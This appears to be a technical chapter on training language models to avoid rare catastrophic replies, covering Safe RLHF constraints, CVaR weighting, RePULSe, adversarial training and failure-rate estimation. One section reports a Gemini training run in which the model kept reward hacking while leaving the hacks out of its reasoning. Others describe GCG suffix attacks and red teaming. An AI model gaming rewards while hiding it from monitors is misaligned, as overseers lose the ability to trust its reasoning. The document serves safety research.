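$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful reply of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for a reply that annotators marked as harmful and −1 for one they marked as safe. The first term ranks the two replies. The other two push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. In effect, each label acts as a comparison between a reply and an imaginary one on the boundary of safety, whose cost is zero. This fixes the cost model's zero point, which ordinary comparisons can't do.

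Label noise still limits how far apart the costs can be. If 1% of the comparisons and 1% of the safety labels are wrong, the best fit gives a safe reply a cost of about −3.9 and a harmful one about +3.9, whether the harm is an insult or a fatal dose. (The costs can spread further where the labels contain no errors.)

The policy's objective is to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on the average cost:

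$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To enforce it, training subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier. After each step, $\lambda$ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. Harm therefore counts for more and more until the policy meets the limit.

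A separate weight also lets developers widen the gap for harm without magnifying errors about style. In the example with 1% wrong labels, the safe and harmful replies differ in cost by 7.8. At β = 1 and $\lambda$ = 1.8, that difference alone makes the harmful reply's odds about a million times smaller at the optimum. Raising $\lambda$ magnifies errors in the cost, but lowering β to get the same effect would also magnify every error in the helpfulness score.

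The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new replies and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts that targeted the current model's weaknesses. The share of replies to the test prompts that people rated harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, which is still about one reply in 41. People also found the final model more helpful than the original. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since Alpaca-7B initially answered about half of the test prompts harmfully.

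### How a limit on the average lets harm through

*Safe RLHF* originally aimed to keep the cost of every reply at or below zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks because it restricts every reply the policy could give. *Safe RLHF* therefore limits the average cost instead, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle.

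The relaxed limit can miss exactly the outputs it should stop. Suppose a policy writes 100 replies, of which 99 cost −1 and one, which recommends a fatal dose, costs +50. The average is

$$\frac{99 \times (-1) + 50}{100} = -0.49$$

so the policy meets a limit of zero. If negative costs count as zero, the average is 50/100 = 0.5, and the policy fails.

A limit of zero on the average harm score can allow half of all replies to be harmful if safe replies score −3.9 and harmful ones +3.9. Lowering the limit to −3 would still allow about 12% of replies to be harmful. To allow only one in a million, developers would have to keep the average within 0.000008 of −3.9, a difference far too small to measure.

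*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation, because very safe replies make up for unsafe ones. The paper demonstrates it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer.

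### Counting only the violations

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation, penalises only positive costs:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

The average of $\max(C,0)$ is zero only if the policy never produces a reply with a positive cost, so if $\lambda$ can grow without bound, this objective is equivalent to a limit on the cost of every reply. Each training step raises $\lambda$ in proportion to this average, and $\lambda$ never falls. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$ to keep training under control, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

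The algorithm splits each batch by cost. For replies with costs of zero or less, the update is based only on helpfulness, so the policy gains nothing by making a safe reply even more cautious. For replies with positive costs, the update balances helpfulness against cost.

The researchers compared the method with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The table shows each policy's average cost, the share of its replies with a cost of zero or less, and the share that GPT-4 judged safe in a separate test.

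| Policy | Average cost | Within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

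After Safe RLHF training, the Alpaca policy's average harm score was far below zero, but more than 9% of its replies were still over the limit. The rectified method cut this share to about 4%. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

The first two columns make all the trained policies look better than they are, because the same cost model was used to train and grade them. GPT-4 judged 28% of the rectified Alpaca policy's replies unsafe. Most of the prompts for those replies came from other datasets, which may explain part of the difference. But harm in the theorem is defined by the cost model's score, so a fatal reply with a cost of −1 still satisfies the limit.

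Like ordinary training, the method also does nothing directly about a harmful reply that the policy never samples.

### Fixed penalties and cost models that react to keywords

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed one:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is now the highest average cost allowed. This looks like the rectified objective, but it takes the average first and discards negative values afterwards. With $d = 0$, the 100 replies in the example average −0.49 and get no penalty at all.

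The paper proves that the optimal policy is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible helpfulness score. The reason is that a larger violation would lose more in penalties than any gain in helpfulness could repay. For scores between 0 and 10, keeping the violation below 0.01 takes a $\lambda$ of 1,000. (The proof assumes that average helpfulness is not negative. If scores can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.)

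This guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach. The researchers also used a much smaller $\lambda$ than the theorem might require. In one experiment, $\lambda$ = 30 brought every reply under the cost model's safety threshold but made many replies much less helpful. A multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 left many replies to jailbreak prompts above the threshold.

The paper also describes how to apply the limit to individual replies when the model is in use. The system samples several candidates and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda\max(C-d, 0)$. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen reply exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With ten candidates, over 90% of replies were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF.

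All of this depends on the cost model, and the paper found that the one from *Safe RLHF* often reacted to alarming words instead of meaning. One reply told a novelist that you cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The model gave it a cost of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as unsafe. A reply refusing to help steal government data got 0.70, apparently because it called the idea dangerous and unethical. A model that reacts to keywords can also miss a harmful reply that doesn't contain them, such as one recommending the wrong dose of a painkiller.

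The researchers trained their own cost model on 2,500 prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe, including safe replies that contained sensitive terms. They then used both models to classify 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF policy. The old model classified 94 as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. The new model classified 786 as safe, and experts agreed on 714.

The new model was clearly better at recognising safe replies, but it passed 72 unsafe ones, while the old model passed 8. About 9% of the replies each model passed were unsafe. For catastrophic harms, those 72 mistakes may matter more than hundreds of needless rejections.

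The two models also differed on XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones. The new model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on replies from two policies, close to the human experts' 0.89 and 0.92, while the old model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

These results seem to conflict with an experiment in *Safe RLHF*, where costs from a safety classifier alone reduced harm much less than costs that also used comparisons. The newer paper's careful choice of training examples may explain the difference. That paper does not test its cost model and fixed penalty separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the trained policy.

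### Testing the limit with high confidence

Developers can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample, so a policy that seems to meet the limit may actually exceed it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts that training did not use. The policy passes only if

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

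where $\bar C$ is the average cost of $m$ test replies, $s$ is their standard deviation and $\tau$ is the limit. The number $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $\delta$, the accepted chance of error. If the policy fails, the method returns no model. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter limit that includes a similar margin.

The method guarantees at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a policy whose true average exceeds the limit. In 30 trials with $\delta$ = 10%, no returned policy exceeded it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30. In single trials with stricter limits of −9 and −12, the new method met both limits and Safe RLHF met neither.

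Even with high confidence in the average, harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose 4,000 test replies have the same mix as before, with one in 100 scoring +50 for harm and the rest −1. The average is −0.49 and the margin is about 0.10, so the policy easily passes a limit of zero, although 40 of the replies recommend a fatal dose.

The test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. Rare extreme costs can make this assumption badly wrong. Suppose one reply in a million costs 2,000,000 and all others cost −1. The true average is +1, so the policy breaks the limit. But a sample of 4,000 replies misses that reply 99.6% of the time. When it does, the sample average is exactly −1 with no spread, and the policy passes. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normal assumption if costs are bounded. In this example it would add a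 margin of about 34,000, so no policy could pass without far more samples.

The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which they may not if attackers adapt, and that the cost model's zero point separates safe replies from unsafe ones. Unlike *Safe RLHF*, this method trains the cost model only on comparisons, which leave the zero point arbitrary for each prompt. Even near certainty that the average cost is below zero therefore doesn't show that the replies are safe.

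### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from a group that includes two of the same researchers, uses the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. It compares the policy with the reference model at every quantile. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a model's replies do not exceed. The policy's distribution is better in the strict sense, called first-order stochastic dominance, if its $Q(q)$ is no higher than the reference model's at any $q$.

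Strict dominance is hard to train for, so the method sets a minimum $\kappa$ for the total reduction:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\; 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights give the average cost, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR. Other choices raise the weight gradually towards the worst replies. To compute the gradient, the method treats the comparison as an optimal transport problem, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest total transport cost.

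The constraint counts reductions in cost relative to the reference model but does not subtract increases. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a cost of +10, and the trained policy again has 99 replies at −1 and one at +50. With equal weights, the reduction is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which is enough to satisfy $\kappa$ = 10 even though the worst cost has risen from 10 to 50. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the reduction is zero and the policy fails the constraint.

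Under the paper's guarantee, the weighted average of the costs falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the weighted increases, so the full reduction of $\kappa$ is certain only if costs do not rise at any quantile with nonzero weight. Chittepu and colleagues report that the increases typically shrink towards zero during training, but the objective does not force them to.

They tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. According to the cost model used in training, 97% of replies were safe with the CVaR weighting, 92% with equal weights and 93% with Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as intended, lower costs in the tail. It was also somewhat less helpful.

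On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest. These figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. An exponential weighting did somewhat better, judged less harmful on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%.

This cost model also learned from comparisons alone, so each prompt's costs have an arbitrary zero point. Measuring average cost relative to the reference model cancels the zero points, because they shift both policies' costs equally. But the method sorts the replies to all prompts together, so harmless replies to prompts with high zero points can still fill the tail, as in risk-averse fine-tuning.

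### Multiplying grades for safety and helpfulness

Developers can also combine the two measures within each reply. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes part of the training of GPT-5, one model grades helpfulness $h$ and another grades safety $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response with a severe violation has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A minor violation gets a partial deduction. The helpfulness grade also gives credit for explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative, so a constructive refusal can get a higher reward than a bare one.

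The researchers compared this with training that rewards correct refusals, keeping everything else the same. Outside reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained on refusals. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model.

The remaining failures also became less severe. When automatic graders marked a reply to a biology prompt as unsafe, they also rated how harmful it was. They rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, so the safety training may not explain the whole change.

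Multiplication stops helpfulness from compensating for harm within one reply, but not across replies. Suppose a policy can always give a cautious answer worth 0.8. It can also attempt a fuller answer that is perfect 90% of the time and a severe violation otherwise, but it can't predict which it will produce. The fuller answer has an average reward of 0.9, so training favours it.

The product also cannot fall below zero. A reply that gives a fatal dose gets the same reward as a safe but completely useless one, and the rewards of any two replies can differ by at most 1. At β = 1, this maximum gap reduces a harmful reply's odds by a factor of only 2.7. Developers who want a larger effect have to lower β or give severe violations a negative reward.

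According to OpenAI's paper, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar preference for replies that follow the safety policy and are also more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

### Whether one number is enough

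These methods all measure helpfulness and harm separately, which raises the older question of whether a single reward can express what people want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines Richard Sutton's claim that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. David Silver and colleagues made a related claim in *Reward is enough* (2021), that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and even risk aversion, and saw methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

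Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the objection to language models in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They argue that in a weighted sum, a high score for one value can hide a critical violation of another. They recommend setting hard limits on matters such as safety and privacy, and pursuing other goals only within those limits. In a pilot test of four current models on 91 difficult prompts, only 13.7% of replies properly recognised and handled the conflict, disagreement or missing information involved. This suggests that ordinary evaluations overlook such failures, but the pilot did not compare models trained with hard limits against models trained on a weighted sum.

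A single reward score could account for catastrophic harm if it penalized a fatal reply enough to outweigh any gain in helpfulness. But the penalties in learned scores are far too small, and a weighted sum of two scores that both understate the harm will understate it too.

A limit on the average cost has the same problem, because it is equivalent to a weighted sum with the right weight. Du and colleagues show that, for a given $\lambda$, the optimal policy is the ordinary optimum with $R - \lambda C$ as the score. Suppose the reference model gives a safe reply and a harmful one equally often, the harmful one scores 2 points higher for helpfulness, and their costs are −3.9 and +3.9. At β = 1, an average limit of zero leads to the same policy as training on $R - 0.26\,C$ with no limit.

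In the *Safe RLHF* experiments, however, the changing multiplier worked better than all seven fixed weights tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. The best fixed weight may have been between the ones tested, or the changing multiplier may have helped because training never reaches the exact optimum. Either way, the multiplier's main advantage is that developers don't have to guess the weight.

Much of the remaining benefit probably comes from better measurement. Annotators agree more when they judge one quality at a time, and safety labels give the harm scale a zero point. When *Safe RLHF* instead collected single overall preferences on the same replies, ordinary training improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less.

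Bao and colleagues also object that weighted sums cannot reach every trade-off between objectives. This matters less for average helpfulness and average cost, because choosing at random between two policies can produce any trade-off between theirs.

A limit on every single output works differently from a limit on the tail. Suppose a harmful reply has a helpfulness of 10 and a cost of 3, and a safe reply has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0. With $\lambda = 2$, the weighted sum is 4 for the harmful reply and 1 for the safe one, but a cost limit of zero on every reply rules out the harmful one however helpful it is. No weighted sum with a finite weight can express that limit, though a single score still can, for instance if every reply over the limit scores minus infinity. A tail limit counts only costs above a cutoff that depends on the policy's other replies. That cutoff moves as the policy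 changes, so developers can't write down the right score in advance.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on an agent's most recent experience. This result matters more for agents that receive a reward after each of many actions than for models scored on a complete reply, because that score can take the whole reply into account.

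A hard limit also makes the position of the boundary more important. If the cost model scores a harmless reply at +0.1, the limit excludes it however useful it is. If it scores a fatal reply at −0.1, the limit allows it, and the policy may learn to prefer that reply for its helpfulness.

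## Bringing rare outputs into training

Even if the score penalises a harmful output correctly, training directly affects only the outputs the policy samples. As the policy improves, it samples harmful outputs less often, so training has fewer chances to make them even rarer. Developers can address this by producing such outputs on purpose and training against them.

### Why progress slows as failures become rarer

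Suppose a policy can give only two replies to the parent's question about the painkiller, a good one that scores 0 and a fatal one that scores $g$ lower. It has one adjustable number for each reply, $\theta_1$ for the fatal one and $\theta_2$ for the good one, and gives the fatal reply with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2}}$$

The expected score is $-gp$. Its gradient is $-gp(1-p)$ for $\theta_1$ and $+gp(1-p)$ for $\theta_2$. Training with exact gradients therefore lowers $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, the log-odds of the fatal reply, at a rate of $2gp(1-p)$. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

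$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2g\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -2g\,p^2$$

where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. The approximation holds for small $p$, and it means that $1/p$ grows at the constant rate $2g$. If the probability starts at $p_0$, then

$$p(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + 2gt}$$

When 1% of labels are wrong, $g$ is 4.6, and reducing fatal replies from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,080 units of training. Reducing them further to 1 in 1,000,000 takes about another 107,600 units.

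When a policy is trained on its own samples, each fatal reply it writes lowers the log-odds of such replies by about the same amount, however rare they have become. Each hundredfold reduction in their rate therefore takes about the same number of sampled fatal replies, but the policy writes them less and less often. With batches of 512 replies, a fatal reply appears about once in 20 batches when the rate is 1 in 10,000, and about once in 2,000 batches when the rate is 1 in a million.

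A larger penalty shortens the wait only in proportion, so a score gap ten times wider makes both stages ten times shorter. GRPO removes this advantage because it divides scores by their standard deviation within a group. If one of 16 replies is fatal and the rest score equally, the fatal one gets a normalised score of −3.9 whether it scored 5 or 5 million below the others.

A KL penalty slows the process further. If β = 1 and the reference model gives the fatal reply once in 100 times, the penalty cancels half of the 4.6 gap by the time the rate falls to 1 in 1,000.

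### Whether the policy generalises from similar outputs

Each reply in the two-reply example has its own adjustable number, but all of a neural network's outputs share the same parameters, so an update to one output also affects others. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways training can make a bad output rarer without sampling it. Training can raise the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for the bad one, or it can lower the probability of similar outputs, and this change can generalise to the bad one. For example, a policy that often gets low scores for mild dosing mistakes might stop recommending fatal doses without ever having sampled one.

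To see how well ordinary training works, the researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). The reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language. They defined a bad output as one containing any token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one by computing the model's predictions for the first token, and then for the second token after each of about 50,000 possible first tokens.

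Two standard algorithms, PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, reduced this probability quickly at first but hardly at all later. The two-reply calculation predicts the same pattern, so sharing parameters did not prevent the slowdown here. But a model has little to generalise from when it trains on a single prompt with two-token answers, and it might have more with longer outputs on many prompts.

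Earlier training stages may also account for much of a model's safety. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning. If this holds for other models, a policy may avoid many harms that it never samples during reinforcement learning. A harm that the earlier stages failed to suppress could remain about as common as it was before reinforcement learning.

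### When the policy avoids the penalty and not the harm

A policy can also generalise in ways developers do not want. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in what the model wrote, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

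Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%.

The penalty applied to hacks that the reasoning revealed, so the model could avoid it either by solving the task properly or by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. Leaving it out also let the model keep the reward for the hack. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and involved shortcuts rather than catastrophes, but the same thing could happen with rare harms. For example, if the score penalises only fatal doses stated in familiar units, the policy can avoid the penalty by changing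 the unit.

Google also says in its report that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This keeps the model's reasoning useful for detecting misbehaviour, but developers then cannot simply turn every failure their monitors catch into a penalty.

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers can also train the model to admit when it takes shortcuts. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, taught models to say when a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, had influenced their answer. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded following wrong hints. Afterwards, 6% of responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% without the earlier training. When the researchers instead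 tried to train models not to be influenced by hints, 99% of responses were undetected hacks. The reward still encouraged the models to follow the hints, so admitting a hack doesn't prevent it, but it gives developers examples they would otherwise miss.

### How RePULSe samples bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues' own method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write low-scoring outputs. This second model is called the proposal model. Its goal is to imitate the target distribution

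$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the target favours low scores. Suppose the policy gives the fatal reply once in 10,000 times, and it again scores 4.6 below the good one. With $k = 1$ it makes up about 1% of the target, and with $k = 2$ about half.

The factor $\pi(y \mid x)$ keeps the target close to what the policy might write, so that training is not spent on gibberish. It also makes the target change as the policy learns. In limited tests, a target based on the fixed reference model worked less well. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the target unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of a learned score does not affect it.

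Each training step has four parts:

1. The proposal model $q$ writes several outputs for a prompt.
2. The method gives each of them a weight proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}/q(y \mid x)$, which corrects for the outputs that the proposal model writes too often or too seldom. The weights add up to one.
3. The policy writes outputs of its own. An update then combines ordinary reinforcement learning on these with a second loss that lowers the probability of the proposal model's outputs, in proportion to their weights.
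4. The proposal model trains to match the target more closely.

The policy's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $w$ is the strength of the second loss and $b$ is the usual baseline.

In the two-reply example, the second loss lowers the log-odds of the fatal reply at a rate of $2w(s-p)$, where $s$ is that reply's share of the target. With $k = 2$, $w = 1$ and a proposal model that imitates the target perfectly, cutting the fatal reply's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes about 52 units of training instead of 107,600. The next hundredfold reduction takes about 5,000 units, because the fatal reply's share of the target is now shrinking too. A larger $k$ delays this slowdown.

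The exponential penalty from the section on tail training would push the policy in the same direction if developers could compute exact gradients. In practice, it can't reduce a failure's probability directly until the policy samples that failure. CVaR training has the same problem and also discards most of its samples.

The proposal model should produce as many different kinds of bad output as possible. If it wrote only painkiller overdoses, the policy would learn nothing from it about dangerous drug combinations. RePULSe therefore trains the proposal model to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma \,\|\, q)$, which is large if the model rarely writes something that is common in the target. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \sigma)$, can be small even if the model writes only one kind of bad output.

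The researchers also tried a target that includes only outputs below a fixed score. It worked less well, perhaps because the proposal model learns nothing from a batch with no such outputs.

### What the RePULSe experiments found

In the two-token experiment, RePULSe reduced the probability of a bad output throughout training and ended with a much lower probability than the standard algorithms did. Average reward was almost the same for all methods.

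The other experiments used longer outputs and 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. An output counted as bad if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers read samples to set the thresholds so that most outputs below them were egregiously bad.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
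| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| An output counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on average reward after subtracting the KL penalty and on the share of bad outputs on new prompts. In the second setting, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the two than ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without the exponential penalty. In the first setting, it did so only among the policies with the fewest bad outputs. RePULSe also did better than a version that drew its bad samples from the policy itself, so the second loss alone does not explain the gain.

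RePULSe draws two sets of samples in each step, one from each model, which roughly doubles the computing time. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates, in two passes through the prompts instead of four.

RePULSe could do this because the policies were already close to their best performance, and two more passes improved the other methods only modestly. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to level off. After two passes, RePULSe could still beat the other methods at two passes, but it was far behind their results after four. The researchers expect it to beat them in these cases too if training runs long enough, but they lacked the computing power to check.

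The RePULSe experiments also included attacks on the trained policies using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt so that the model gives a chosen bad answer. For each of ten prompts, the attack optimised a ten-token string over 250 steps, and 1,000 outputs were then sampled. The attack succeeded if even one output scored below the threshold. The test is demanding because a policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing such an output on each sample would fail 63% of the time. RePULSe seemed to lower the attack's success rate, but ten prompts are too few to be sure.

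None of this shows that the method can make one-in-a-million failures rarer in a leading model. Even the larger policy had only about a billion parameters, and 10,000 test outputs would usually contain no such failure. The tests also used the training reward model to identify bad outputs, so they provide little evidence about harms that model misses.

Zhao and colleagues expect the search to become harder with better models. The proposal model has to keep finding new kinds of bad output while the target changes. If the original policy rarely produces bad outputs, the proposal model has little to learn from. Strong KL penalties kept the outputs varied in these experiments, which may have made the search easier than it would be in a larger training run.

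A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if someone stole or released it, because developers deliberately train it to be harmful. They may still want one because it can also help measure how often failures still occur.

### Searching for prompts or for outputs

RePULSe searches for bad outputs to given prompts. In red teaming, people or a language model trained for the purpose search instead for prompts that make the policy misbehave. Developers then train the policy on the results, which is called adversarial training. If an unusual prompt raises the rate of fatal replies from one in a million to one in ten, ordinary sampling during training will produce many of them.

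Training on such a request helps the parent only if what the policy learns carries over to ordinary questions. A policy could learn to refuse when asked to play a careless doctor and still give an ordinary parent a fatal dose one time in a million. Searching for bad outputs to the parent's own question avoids this problem, because training on them lowers the fatal reply's probability on that question. But this search misses failures on prompts outside the training set, even a prompt on which the policy fails one time in ten. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two searches can be combined by having a proposal model generate more bad outputs to the prompts that red teaming finds.

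The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran an early test of adversarial training against rare failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a language model to continue stories without any character being injured. A classifier read each proposed continuation and rejected it if the estimated chance of an injury was above a threshold. The researchers counted any injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

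The team first trained the classifier on continuations of fan fiction. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to recognise, and GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. Contractors also rewrote other examples using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples so far.

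Contractors initially needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the classifier with the tool and 20 minutes without it. After all three rounds, they needed 26 and 44 minutes. Classifiers trained only on the earlier kinds of attack also took longer to fool with the tool, so some of what they had learned carried over to a new kind of attack. The remaining failures seemed milder too. In a small sample, the worst example that fooled the original classifier described a character losing a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died. The researchers could still produce examples of direct injury with the tool.

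The test showed no improvement on ordinary stories. Among about 100,000 new continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Adversarial training may have made failures on ordinary stories rarer, but a test with so few misses could not detect even a halving of the failure rate.

Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any continuation that it estimated had more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, which excluded roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. But a question about a drug dose has few right answers, so a filter this strict might reject them all.

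Redwood Research later wrote that it had fallen short of its hope to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, and the team had tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. Researchers have since automated much of the search for attacks, for example in *ARES*.

### What the score has to recognise

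These searches need a way to identify a catastrophe when it appears. If the reward model gives both replies in the two-reply example the same score, the fatal reply's share of the target equals its probability under the policy. The rate $2w(s-p)$ is then zero, and RePULSe's second loss has no effect. If the fatal reply scores higher than the good one, its share is smaller than its probability, so the second loss makes it more common.

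As with CVaR, clumsy but harmless replies can hide a fatal one if they score even lower. Suppose 10% of the policy's replies are clumsy and score −5, one in a million is fatal and scores −4, and the rest score 1. With $k = 2$, the clumsy replies make up almost the entire target. The fatal reply's share is about 1.4 in a million, barely higher than in the policy. A separate harm score would help here too.

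Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could detect a catastrophe in any new example, at least for the tens of thousands of outputs the team could have checked during training. They chose injuries in stories partly because contractors without special knowledge could recognise them, whereas recognising many fatal doses would require a pharmacist.

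## Estimating how often catastrophic outputs remain

After training, developers need to know the remaining rate, the probability that the policy still produces a catastrophic output. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample outputs and count the failures, but when failures are rare, the count is usually zero.

### What a clean test proves

If the policy fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

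$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ sampled outputs contain no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. After 3,000 samples without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures a day for a service that produces a billion outputs a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million samples without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 samples raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

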